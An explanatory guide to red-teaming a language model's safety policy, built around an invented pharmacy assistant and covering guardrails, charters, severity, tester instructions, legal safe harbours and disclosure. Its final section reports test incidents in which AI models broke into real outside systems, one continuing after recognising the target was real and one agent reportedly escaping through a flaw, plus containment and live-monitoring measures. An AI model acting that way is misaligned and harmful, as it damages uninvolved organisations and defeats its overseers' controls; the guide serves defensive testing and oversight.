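# Red-Teaming a Language Model's Safety Policy: Charters, Independent Reviewers, Tracked Findings and Restricted Disclosure

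## What a red team for a safety policy does

Red-teaming a safety policy means trying, with permission, to make a language-model system break its own written rules, so that somebody can fix the weakness before it hurts anyone. The people who try this, often with automated tools, are the red team. The company that built the model can run the exercise, as can a company that uses someone else's model in its product. Either way, the policy has to come first, because without one a tester may find an answer alarming but cannot show that it was a failure.

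### The policy and its guardrails

A safety policy is the set of written rules on what a system must refuse, what it may do, and what it may do only under certain conditions. Conditional rules are harder to test because the tester has to check the condition as well as the answer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November 2026, contain several. For instance, users may not build tools that give other people tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". This rule applies to the people who use the models, so a company that deploys a model has to turn such rules, along with its own and the law's, into rules for how its product behaves.

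In an invented example, a pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. Under one rule in its safety policy, the assistant must not calculate a prescription dose for a named child, but it must give the general information in the medicine's leaflet and refer the parent to a pharmacist. The assistant can break any of these three requirements. If it declines to discuss the medicine at all, it gives no child a wrong dose, but it makes a false refusal, which is a refusal of a request that the policy allows.

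Writing down a rule does not change the software. When OpenAI revised its policies in October 2025 to bar tailored legal or medical advice without a professional involved, *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a client note from the law firm Baker Donelson, pointed out that people could still ask the tools medical and legal questions. The mechanisms that enforce a policy are called guardrails. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the guardrails around the company's own models, and most of them have a counterpart in the pharmacy.

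| Layer | How it works | In the pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer rewards the model for declining some requests and for handling others with care | The model may already be wary of children's doses before the chain adds anything |
| Standing instructions | The model receives a fixed text (the "system prompt") along with every conversation | The chain writes its rule on children's doses here |
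| Input and output filters | Separate models, called classifiers, read the conversation as it runs and flag violations | A filter stops an answer that contains a dose worked out for one child |
| Steering | After a flag, the system adds further instructions in the middle of the conversation | The model gets a reminder to refer the parent to a pharmacist |
| Tool permissions | The operator decides which tools the model may use, and can switch one off | The assistant cannot open the chain's dosing software |
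| Monitoring and account enforcement | Staff look for patterns across many conversations, then warn users or close accounts | Staff notice one account that keeps asking for individual doses |

The last layer depends on the deployer keeping records. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, a help page for companies that build on its models, advises them to store an ID with each API call and to consider assigning an ID to each user, so that they can trace a violation to its source.

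Different people control different rows of that table. The chain can rewrite its standing instructions the same day. It probably cannot retrain the model, because the model belongs to a supplier. If the weakness is in training, the chain can either complain to the supplier or add a filter to compensate.

### Failures of the rule and failures of the guardrail

Suppose a parent gives the assistant her son's name and weight and gets back a dose in millilitres. The rule was clear and the assistant broke it, so a guardrail failed. If she gives his age and weight but not his name, a rule about "a named child", read literally, does not cover her request, though the danger to the boy is the same. If the leaflet prints doses by weight band and the assistant reads out the row that fits him, it is unclear whether that counts as general leaflet information or a calculation. No filter can settle that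 question, however well it works, so someone with authority over the policy has to decide what the rule means and rewrite it. In this work, a finding is a documented case in which the system broke its policy or the policy proved unclear or wrong.

Anthropic distinguishes, at least on paper, between testing its policies and the safety evaluations it runs before a release, which check whether the model adheres to the usage policy as written. In the policy tests, which it calls Policy Vulnerability Testing, outside experts in fields such as terrorism, child safety and mental health identify areas of concern and stress-test the policies against them. But these tests also involve giving the model hard prompts and examining its responses, and the results are used to improve training and detection as well as the rules. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic ran one such test with the Institute for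 Strategic Dialogue to examine when Claude might give outdated information. In response, it added a banner that directed users to an authoritative source on voting.

Both cases start with an answer that someone thinks is wrong, and the diagnosis comes afterwards. It is easier when the policy spells out more. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) contrasts harmful text with security holes in ordinary software, which are usually reproducible and fairly easy to rate for severity. Whether text is harmful is more subjective, and the paper holds that judging it takes a detailed policy covering a wide range of scenarios. A red team that works from a one-line rule will spend much of its time arguing about what counts as harmful.

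### Benchmarks and audits

A red team changes its prompts as it goes and presses harder wherever the early answers look weak. A benchmark instead gives every model the same fixed set of questions and scores the answers. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the British communications regulator, gives the example of a test from the industry group ML Commons, which has more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm and uses software to mark the answers and give each model a safety score.

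Bullwinkel and colleagues write as members of Microsoft's AI red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. One of their eight lessons is that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking, for two main reasons. First, a benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined, while a model with a new ability may cause harm that no existing question tests for. For example, the team examined whether a language model joined to speech software could talk people into a scam, because models had become more persuasive than the chatbots that existing tests were designed for. Second, the stakes depend on how a model is used. The same model may help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another, and no common set of questions can capture that difference.

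The Microsoft team also plays the part of users who mean no harm. It considers harmful content probably worse when an ordinary user stumbles on it than when an attacker extracts it, and complains that most safety research looks only at attackers. For the pharmacy, ordinary users are nearly all of the problem, because the person most likely to get an individual dose from the assistant is a worried parent late at night who doesn't know there is a rule against giving one.

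Benchmarks are still much better than red-teaming for comparing results. Ofcom lists this as a limit of red-teaming, since the results of different exercises are hard to compare when the attacks differ. The two methods can inform each other. At Microsoft, partner teams run the benchmarks, and the red team's findings can become questions in new ones. The Microsoft account is a team's description of its own work, and it includes five case studies but no count of how many findings the product teams fixed.

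In an audit, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term, outside experts verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and measure its systems and practices against its stated policies, regulation and industry best practice. To do that, auditors need non-public material such as governance records and interviews with staff. If the pharmacy chain tells its insurer that it tests every new version of the assistant, an auditor asks to see the records of those tests, while a red teamer tries to get the assistant to give the dose.

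The red team's records may well become evidence in an audit, but Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, repeat an older warning by Wood and Duggan that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one risks reducing how much people share about possible vulnerabilities. The red team needs the engineers who built the assistant to share what they know about its weaknesses.

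### A short history, and the charge of theatre

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, traces red-teaming to the devil's advocates of the Catholic Church, to wargames, and to the "tiger teams" that assessed the reliability of aerospace vehicles. The name came from the US military, which by the 1960s was using a red team to model Soviet behaviour against a blue team representing the United States. The methods of these early exercises are not necessarily current practice. Computer security adopted red-teaming partly through hackers, whom it had first regarded as criminals. Governments and the press treated hackers as a menace in the 1980s, but in 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker group L0pht to testify about security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report flaws. A security red team in this tradition examines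 an organisation's people and procedures as well as its machines.

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older kinds of machine learning. Language model developers followed in 2022. That February, Google DeepMind published a method for using one language model to generate test cases for another. In August, Anthropic reported on crowdworkers it had asked to provoke harmful answers, letting them decide what was harmful. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 the same month. There were 41 of them, according to *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of cases from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

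The same collection describes how Microsoft tested GPT-4 twice. More than 20 of its specialists first probed the raw model. More than 50 then tested Bing Chat, the product built on it, in weekly rounds with the guardrails in place. The second group started from the first group's list of risks and still found new ones, which supports testing the finished product as well as the model.

President Biden's executive order on AI in late 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times, in terms that Feffer and colleagues found strikingly vague. To assess whether the practice was at risk of becoming security theatre, which reassures people without protecting them, they examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, most of them by large developers. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six exercises, but no developer decided against releasing its model.

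That last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a developer may repair a fault and then have good reason to release. Outsiders often could not tell whether this had happened, because companies were vague about their repairs and only half of the cases came with public examples of what had gone wrong. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes for a task also tended to return to whatever harm was quickest to produce, so harder ones might go untested. The paper warned that under such conditions red-teaming could be reduced to "approval-stamping". It granted that companies might do more in private than they disclosed, and noted that in every case red-teaming had exposed harms that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Its objection was to the use of the term as an answer to every worry about safety.

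Parts of the complaint still apply. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds that the practice remains too narrowly focused on technical flaws in models, and Brundage and colleagues report in 2026 that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. It is harder to tell from the outside whether the exercises themselves have become less loose.

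### From charter to disclosure

Ofcom describes four stages: assemble the team and set its objectives, develop the attacks and run them, analyse the results, then act on the findings and perhaps publish them. The fourth stage covers a lot of work, and Feffer and colleagues found less public information about it than about the others. Dividing it into smaller steps helps, so that each step produces something another person can check. The pharmacy's exercise would then run as follows.

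1. **Charter.** Before testing starts, the chain and the red team agree a document that fixes the purpose, scope, access, authority and reporting of the exercise. It names the rule on children's doses, in wording chosen with care, since instructions to testers affect what they find. It also records who gave permission. OpenAI's policies, for one, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", so a chain that builds on a supplier's model should check the supplier's terms first.
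2. **Test.** Reviewers, the members of the red team, play parents of various kinds and adapt as they learn. Some come from inside the chain and some from outside. An independent reviewer is one whose pay, selection, access and right to report do not depend on the people whose work is under test, and independence comes in degrees. The reviewers log every attempt, including the failures, because the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system produced what the policy forbids.
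3. **Ticket.** Each finding gets a tracked record with an owner, a severity, a due date and a condition for closing it. A weakness that lives only in a slide deck has no owner.
4. **Change.** The owner alters a guardrail, or has the policy rewritten. At Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. Afterwards comes a retest, a fresh attempt to reproduce the finding and its close variants. Somebody must also check that a parent who asks what the leaflet says still gets an answer.
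5. **Regression test.** The chain stores a test for the repaired failure and runs it on every new version, to see whether the failure has come back. The supplier may update the model without any thought of children's doses.
6. **Disclosure.** The chain first tells those who can fix the flaw, and tells the public later and in less detail, an order known as coordinated disclosure. What it publishes is the failure class, a description general enough to guide a repair elsewhere. It holds back the working recipe, the prompt or procedure that a stranger could copy.

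Testing and repair seldom finish in one round. Microsoft repeatedly tested and repaired its Phi-3 language models in what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles, and they caution that a fix can introduce a new risk. For example, a filter strict enough to catch every individual dose might also block the printed dosing table that the pharmacy assistant has a duty to pass on.

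## Writing the charter

The company and its red team agree on the charter before testing starts. It becomes useful in the last week, when a reviewer gets an alarming answer from the model and somebody objects that the test was never meant to cover that, or that the answer came from an old version.

Two public documents come close to a template for a charter. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI sets up tests by outside experts in four steps. OpenAI chooses reviewers who suit the goals, decides which versions of the model they get, gives them interfaces and instructions, and turns the results into data and repeatable evaluations. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) gives a fifteen-step procedure for companies that build or provide systems based on language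 models. Its closest equivalent to a charter is a proposal to management that covers the purpose of the exercise, the threats, the system, the make-up of the red team, the schedule and the cost.

OpenAI often doesn't know yet what a new model can do, so much of its method is for finding risks nobody has listed. The Japanese procedure is closer to ordinary security testing and starts from a system diagram and an imagined attacker. A charter for testing a written policy needs parts of both, and it also has to quote the policy.

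### The decision and the clauses

The first entry states the decision the test will inform and who will make it. For the pharmacy chain, the decision is whether to release a new version of its assistant as it stands, release it with changes, or hold it back. In the exercises that Feffer and Sinha's 2024 survey examined, outsiders often couldn't tell what the testing had changed. If the charter states the decision in advance, anyone can check afterwards whether the findings affected it.

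The decision also determines what kind of claim the results must support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds: that a model is capable of something, that its safeguards hold against a given behaviour or attack, and that one system does better than another under equal conditions. The pharmacy needs the second kind, so its reviewers should push the model as hard as a real customer might. If the chain were choosing between two suppliers, it would need the third kind, and would have to test both systems with the same tasks and the same budget. Reviewers who adapted their questions as they went would spoil that comparison.

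The policy clauses under test come next, copied word for word with the date of the version. The pharmacy's clause contains three duties, and a reviewer who has read only "test for harmful medical advice" will probably miss the two about the leaflet and the pharmacist. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, discusses the complaint that popular lists of risks are too general for most exercises because each setting has its own norms and ways of talking.

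Ahmad and colleagues suggest questions of this general kind for medicine, such as whether the model has become over-confident or invents more citations. These are useful to a developer exploring a new model, but they won't help a reviewer decide whether reading out one row of a leaflet's dosing table breaks the pharmacy's rule. After a campaign, OpenAI's staff have to work out which examples fall under an existing policy and whether to write a new one for the rest. Ahmad and colleagues call this a key challenge. Quoting the policy clauses in the charter gets part of that work done before the campaign. The charter can also list phrases already known to be unclear, such as "named child", and specify who will rule on them.

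### Users and adversaries

Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking of each area of testing, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In the pharmacy, the main risk is that the assistant goes along with a well-meaning parent and a child gets the wrong dose. The Japan AI Safety Institute defines red-teaming in terms of attackers, but it also asks for scenarios in which users come across harmful information by accident. It suggests basing personas on the kinds of people who will use the system. The pharmacy's personas might include a father asking at two in the morning, a grandmother who has thrown away the leaflet, and a carer who keeps asking after a refusal.

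Computer security has a stricter practice called threat modelling, which means writing down who the adversary is, what they want and what means they have. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams often do this badly by concentrating on the model alone, overlooking easier routes to the same goal, or imagining adversaries without checking them against real incidents. It advises making the threat model as specific as possible and keeping to it closely.

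The charter's choice of adversary determines several of its other entries. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which concerns attacks on AI laboratories, proposes specifying the red team's composition, resources and permissions separately for each grade of adversary. A red team imitating a well-funded state might receive an insider's credentials and access to the building. A parent, by contrast, has a phone, limited patience and no knowledge of the assistant's standing instructions. If reviewers send the assistant thousands of automated prompt variants, they may well find a real weakness, but the result is little evidence of what parents are likely to meet. OpenAI warns that a weak attack supports only a narrow claim about simple prompting, and that too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

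### The version and the access

Identifying the system under test takes more than the model's name. OpenAI wants reports to give the model, its reasoning setting, the tools it could use, the software around it and the safeguards in force. For the pharmacy, this means the supplier's exact model version and the chain's own standing instructions, filters and tool permissions. The supplier may update the model during the exercise, so the reviewers should record the version with each attempt.

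Then the parties have to decide which guardrails to leave on. Ahmad and colleagues compare four arrangements:

| What the reviewers test | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model without added protections | Early signs of what the model can do, in time to influence training | The safety of the product that people will use; the model is also awkward to work with |
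| An unreleased model with some protections | Refusals, and abilities added late in training | The safety of the finished product |
| An unreleased model with protections on the model and the system | Some of the filters and other outer layers | Possibly account enforcement and the detection of misuse |
| The released product | Everything a user meets, including enforcement | The chance to find a fault before users do |

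A deployer usually cannot have the first arrangement, but it can switch off its own filter to learn what the model would say if the filter failed. To decide on release, the chain needs to know what customers will see, so the filter should stay on. The log can still show which layer stopped each answer. If the model wrote out a dose forty times and the filter caught it every time, no customer would see a failure, but the chain would know that it was relying on a single filter.

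The Japan AI Safety Institute also raises the choice of where to test. Testing on the live service can slow it down and set off alarms, but a separate copy may give different results. Most deployers will prefer to use the copy, with rules about permission and containment.

Access also covers what the reviewers know about the system. In a black-box test they know nothing about its internals, which is closest to an outside attacker's position. In a white-box test they have the design and specifications, so they can target particular defences. Grey-box tests fall in between. According to the institute, a commercial model basically allows only black-box testing, and its supplier may provide few logs, whereas a company can give reviewers access to the internals of whatever it built itself. The pharmacy's reviewers could therefore read the standing instructions but not inspect the model underneath.

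Ahmad and colleagues point out that the interface matters too. Testing through the customer's chat window stays close to real use. Direct API access lets reviewers send many prompts. A specialised platform can show them several answers side by side, but it steers them towards narrower tasks.

### Hours, money and severity

A finding of "no failures" means little without a statement of how much effort went into the search. OpenAI cites a test of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of that range. The figure comes from software agents doing long technical tasks and can't be used to predict results for parents and medicines. But the advice on reporting still applies. If more effort might have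 changed a result, the report should present it as the result at that level of effort and include the hours spent.

The timing of testing needs as much thought as the number of hours. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends planning around the release date and leaving enough time for repairs. If testing ends just before launch, there is little time to fix a serious problem, and people are likely to argue about its severity instead.

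The main reason to fix the severity scale beforehand is that once a finding exists, whoever owns the release date has a motive to call it moderate. At OpenAI, reviewers record a risk level on a set scale, which might be as simple as low, medium and high, and note how they decided. In the Japanese procedure, the red team and people from the business estimate the damage in each risk scenario before the attacks begin, and the system's managers weigh likelihood against damage afterwards. A charter can combine these approaches by defining each level with an example from the product. It should also place false refusals on the scale so that reviewers can record them. The rating for each finding belongs in its ticket.

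The institute also wants an agreed level of confirmation, meaning a standard of proof. Reviewers might have to show only that a failure is possible, give evidence that it is likely, or make it happen. A language model can answer the same question well one time and badly the next, so the charter should also specify how many times a reviewer must repeat a successful attempt.

### Who reads, who changes, when it stops

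The Japan AI Safety Institute provides for two reports. The people who carried out the attacks write the first, describing what they did and found, and check the facts with the system's managers. The managers then write the final report, which adds the effect on the business and possible remedies, and present it to senior management if necessary. The managers know the business best, but this arrangement has the people responsible for the system write the report that others use to make decisions. The charter can correct this with one sentence requiring that the reviewers' own report go to the decision-maker unedited, with the managers' reply attached. An urgent and serious finding shouldn't wait for either report, and the institute recommends agreeing in advance on how to report it.

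The scope of a test tends to change because reviewers learn things along the way. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company's internal teams set the first priorities and outside reviewers later refine or widen them. The Japanese procedure lets the scope vary between attack scenarios and lets the system's managers help set it, as long as the attack planners keep their independence.

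A charter should have different rules for widening the scope and narrowing it. Reviewers usually want to widen it because they have noticed something, and managers may want to narrow it for the same reason. Under a fair charter, reviewers can follow a lead within their allotted hours, but anyone who removes a topic must give a written reason that goes into the report. Similarly, the institute requires the report to describe any high-risk scenario that the team decides not to run on social or other grounds.

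The last entry should give two end dates, one for the attacks and a later one for the reviewers' duties. The attacks stop when the allotted hours run out, or earlier if a stopping condition is met. The reviewers should stay on longer because repairs may take time to begin. Under the Japanese procedure, the red team is dissolved once management has approved an improvement plan, which may be before any repairs have started. The procedure recommends later checks, with further red-teaming if necessary, but by then the people who know how each failure came about may have moved on.

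### How instructions change the findings

Reviewers may read only instructions drawn from the charter, and the wording of those instructions affects what they find. The best evidence so far comes from *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The title refers to a well-known finding in psychology that people respond differently to the same problem when its wording changes.

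A review of 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, found that their instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text of the instructions: how specifically they name the risk, how long they are, whether they contain examples, and whether they define harm. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the target, the rules of conduct, the roles, the marking, the reporting format, the limits on time and queries, whether people work at the same time, and their incentives. The range on each was wide. Instructions ran from a single line to several hundred words, and time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises testing the same system for the same harm could give their testers almost entirely different instructions.

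The researchers then ran a controlled simulation in which language models played the testers. They took five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human testers. They had a model rewrite each set for three areas of harm (to people's autonomy, to their bodies and to their minds) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The broadest level named the whole area, such as physical harm. The middle level named a part of it, such as loss of life, and the narrowest added one specific harm, such as making a particular poison.

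The same model wrote 100 attacks for each version, and the researchers tried every attack on five target models. That gave 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 produced a valid response. Another model scored each response out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack. Only the instructions varied between versions.

| Area of harm | Broad risk named | Part of the area named | One specific harm named |
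|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.153 |
| Physical | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| Psychological | 0.207 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| All three | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.173 |

Overall, the attack success rate fell and then partly recovered as the instructions became more specific. The recovery came entirely from psychological harm. In the other two areas, attacks succeeded less often the more precisely the instructions named the harm.

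The other differences were larger. Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 0.217, compared with 0.144 for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a rate of 0.151, compared with 0.187 for those that did not. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition draws a boundary that may trigger a refusal. Short and long instructions had higher success rates (0.180 and 0.192) than medium-length ones (0.149).

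How the instructions name the harm can change the result a report gives. GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, gave way in 13.9% of attempts when the instructions named physical harm in general, 5.1% when they named loss of life, and 5.3% when they named one specific harm. The researchers' explanation is that naming a grave harm outright triggers the model's refusals, while vaguer requests are more likely to get through. A report that gave only the 5.1% figure would make the same model look nearly three times as safe as a report that gave only the 13.9% figure.

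This effect can be overstated, because a broad instruction leaves the attacker free to pursue milder harms that are easier to obtain, and the success rate gives mild and grave harms equal weight, as the researchers acknowledge. The effect is also modest overall. The measured properties of the instructions explained about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the source text, the area of harm and the target model raised that to about 10%. Still, moving from one area of harm to another shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for a change of target model.

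The study also has firmer limits. No human tester took part, and a model's difficulty with a formal definition may not predict how a pharmacist would read one. The main targets were five open-weight models, one of them heavily compressed to fit the hardware, which may have weakened its guardrails. A single automated judge did all the scoring.

The researchers assigned the area of harm and the level of detail, but only observed the length, the examples and the definitions. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so comparing documents with and without examples means comparing two small groups that also differ in other ways. The result for definitions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). I would not remove the definitions from a charter on this evidence, because whoever judges the answers needs them.

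Repeating the experiment with an unnamed commercial model produced the same main patterns, though more attacks succeeded when that model was the attacker and fewer when it was the target. The results are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one small attacking model, but the objections about human testers and the source texts remain.

Even if the exact sizes do not hold up, a narrow charter can produce a clean result because it limits what reviewers look for. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an attack success rate is impossible to interpret without the instructions behind it, and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that nobody was asked to look for. They found that some teams release their full instructions, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and some mention red-teaming without describing the instructions at all. Where the wording is too dangerous to share, a report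 can still describe it along the thirteen dimensions. The pharmacy has no such reason to withhold its instructions, since they would not help an attacker much.

### Open or narrow scope

The case for an open scope is that reviewers may find harms nobody thought to list. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* says the main aim of AI red-teaming is to view the whole "harm surface" of a system. It repeats the criticism that in-house tests favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users might name. For example, a reviewer told to check only a pharmacy model's answers about children's doses may miss an answer that wrongly tells a pregnant customer a medicine is safe.

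An open scope also has drawbacks. Reviewers without direction drift towards whatever is quick to find, as the crowdworkers in the 2024 survey did. Their results are also hard to turn into a rate, because each reviewer tries something different. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* adds that there are more risks than anyone can test, so a team has to test the serious ones first.

Both published methods allow for broad or focused testing. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the first test, before release, to cover the whole system, but accepts later tests that focus on one scenario or threat. Ahmad and colleagues give open-ended instructions when the aim is to discover new risks, and structured ones, with set areas and reporting formats, when the team already knows which risks it is worried about.

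Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate the attacker from the harm. The security researchers want precision about who attacks and with what means, while the experiment by Feffer and colleagues varied the harm named in the instructions and kept the attacker the same. A charter can describe a tired parent in detail and still leave open what might go wrong in the conversation.

I think reviewers testing a policy should spend most of their hours on its clauses, because the decision depends on them, but should have some hours reserved for open exploration. The open exploration should probably come first, because reviewers can't forget a detailed brief once they have studied it. I infer this order from the framing effect, and the experiment did not test it. Exploring first also wastes some time while the reviewers learn how the product works.

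### The pharmacy's charter

The pharmacy chain has three weeks and six reviewers with 40 hours each, for a total of 240 hours. In the first week, each reviewer spends ten hours on open exploration, with a brief of a few lines. The other 180 hours go to the clause on children's doses, with definitions and worked examples. The one-page charter reads as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The chain's management will decide whether to release the new version of the assistant as it is, release it with changes, or hold it back. |
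| Clause under test | "The assistant must not calculate a prescription dose for a named child. It must give the general information in the medicine's leaflet and refer the parent to a pharmacist." Reviewers test all three duties. The policy's owner rules on unclear cases, such as a child whose parent gives an age and weight but no name, and reviewers record each one as a finding. |
| Users and adversaries | Parents and other carers who mean well, including some who persist after a refusal. The test leaves out automated attacks, dishonest staff and theft of customers' data. |
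| System | A separate copy of the new version with every filter, instruction and tool permission set as customers will meet it. An annex lists the settings and the supplier's model version. The log shows which guardrail stopped an answer. The test does not cover the monitoring of accounts. |
| Access | In week one, the customer's chat window only. In weeks two and three, also the standing instructions and a description of the filters. |
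| Time and people | Six reviewers for three weeks, 240 hours in all: 60 for open exploration and 180 for the clause. Annexes hold the reviewers' contracts, the supplier's permission and the rules of conduct. |
| Severity | High: the assistant gives a dose worked out for one child, even a correct one. Medium: it withholds leaflet information or fails to refer the parent. Low: it does all it should, but in words that a parent could misread. Outside the clause, reviewers grade by the likely injury. |
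| Proof | The reviewer saves the whole conversation, repeats the attempt in a new one, and records every result, including the failures to reproduce it. |
| Report | Reviewers send their report unedited to management and the policy's owner, and the engineers attach a reply. A high finding goes to both the same day. The report includes the full instructions given to reviewers in each week. |
| Changes of scope | Reviewers may follow a new lead within their hours. Only management may remove a topic, in writing, and the report gives the reason. |
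| End | Testing stops after three weeks or 240 hours, whichever comes first. The reviewers' duties end when every finding has an owner and they have handed over what a retest will need. |

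## Rules of conduct during the test

The rules of conduct specify what reviewers may do to the system, what they must leave alone and when they must stop. Some rules protect the reviewers from legal action and from the effects of what they read. Others protect people who aren't involved in the test, such as a customer whose record is in the system's database.

### Permission to test

A red team tries to get answers that the provider's rules forbid, so the team can end up in breach of contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that a usage policy generally bars people from drawing out various undesirable answers, including many that no law forbids, and that anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the terms of service, which legally bind the user. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that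 no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. By the brief's reading of the leading companies' terms, a researcher risked a ban or even legal action.

Terms written for other purposes can have the same effect. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel's summary of a 2025 paper with 34 authors, mentions bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", which a company could read broadly enough to cover a red team's scripts. It proposes a safe harbour, in which the provider publishes rules for testers and promises not to take legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that the researcher broke those rules.

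In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, issued a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to sue the researcher. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim.

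In return, researchers have to use what they learn mainly to make the system or its users safer. HackerOne's model text lists conduct that may fall short, such as withholding findings until somebody pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, or copying the system to build a competitor. HackerOne asks researchers to check first if they are unsure. Under its guidance, the company should not decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith, and it may not withdraw the protection afterwards. If it could, it might revoke its permission as soon as it saw an embarrassing finding. HackerOne sells these programmes and so has an interest in recommending them, but its terms are specific enough for a reviewer to hold a company to them once it adopts them.

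A safe harbour covers only what the adopter owns or controls. According to the same model text, the adopter cannot authorise research on other companies' AI systems, and its promise does not bind those companies. The pharmacy chain can therefore promise not to sue over tests of its standing instructions and filters, but it cannot authorise tests of the underlying model. Its reviewers have a contract with the chain but not with the model's supplier, so the chain has to obtain the supplier's written consent before testing starts. The consent has to name the account, the dates and the kinds of test.

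A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors either. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced it would stop seeking charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the country's main anti-hacking law. CyberScoop describes HackerOne's text as an attempt to get companies to offer similar protection to people who study flaws in AI. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into giving bad medical advice may not be doing "security research" as the department meant it.

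Most of what developers offered in 2026 was narrower than what the researchers had asked for. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, a programme that accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks even when they involve no security hole. According to SecurityBrief UK, the programme's rules exclude at least some general bypasses of content policy. Tests of certain connections to third-party tools must also comply with the third parties' terms, so OpenAI cannot give permission on their behalf.

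Other programmes admit testers by application. OpenAI asks for a short application and a signed non-disclosure agreement for its bounty on biological risks. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new way around its classifiers that works across a set of harmful biological questions, and it shares those questions only with accepted participants. The HackerOne page for a disclosure programme that Anthropic has since closed lists a safe harbour for security research but leaves the field for AI research blank. The replacement programme may have different settings. None of these programmes covers a reviewer testing another company's pharmacy assistant, so the reviewer still needs the supplier's letter.

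### Keeping the test contained

Unlike a model that can only write text, which does harm through its readers, a model with tools can act directly on other people's computers. In 2026, several models did so during tests that were supposed to be sealed. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests overseen by the same Israeli company, Irregular.

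The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models had been told to attack fictional targets, and when they came across real ones, they mostly took them for part of the exercise. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, another noticed signs of the real internet but found reasons to dismiss them, and a third stopped. The earliest incident was in April, but nobody at either company noticed until late July.

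Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure at Bloomberg's conference, and said the isolation controls had not been set up as intended. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's and Anthropic's incidents to configuration errors, and distinguishes them from an earlier breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped on its own through an unknown flaw. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had got into another company's systems after Irregular mistakenly left it with internet access. Most of this evidence comes from the companies involved, and Lahav has published few technical details. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, about a review with access to all the transcripts.

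Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every partner that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to add others:

- The test runs in an isolated environment with no internet access by default. Its only outside connection goes to the model, and somebody verifies this before every evaluation.
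- Before the real runs, the partner has the model look for ways out under close human supervision, and confirms that the task can be solved. A model that can't reach its intended target tends to go looking elsewhere.
- The prompt states the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows each run as it happens. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

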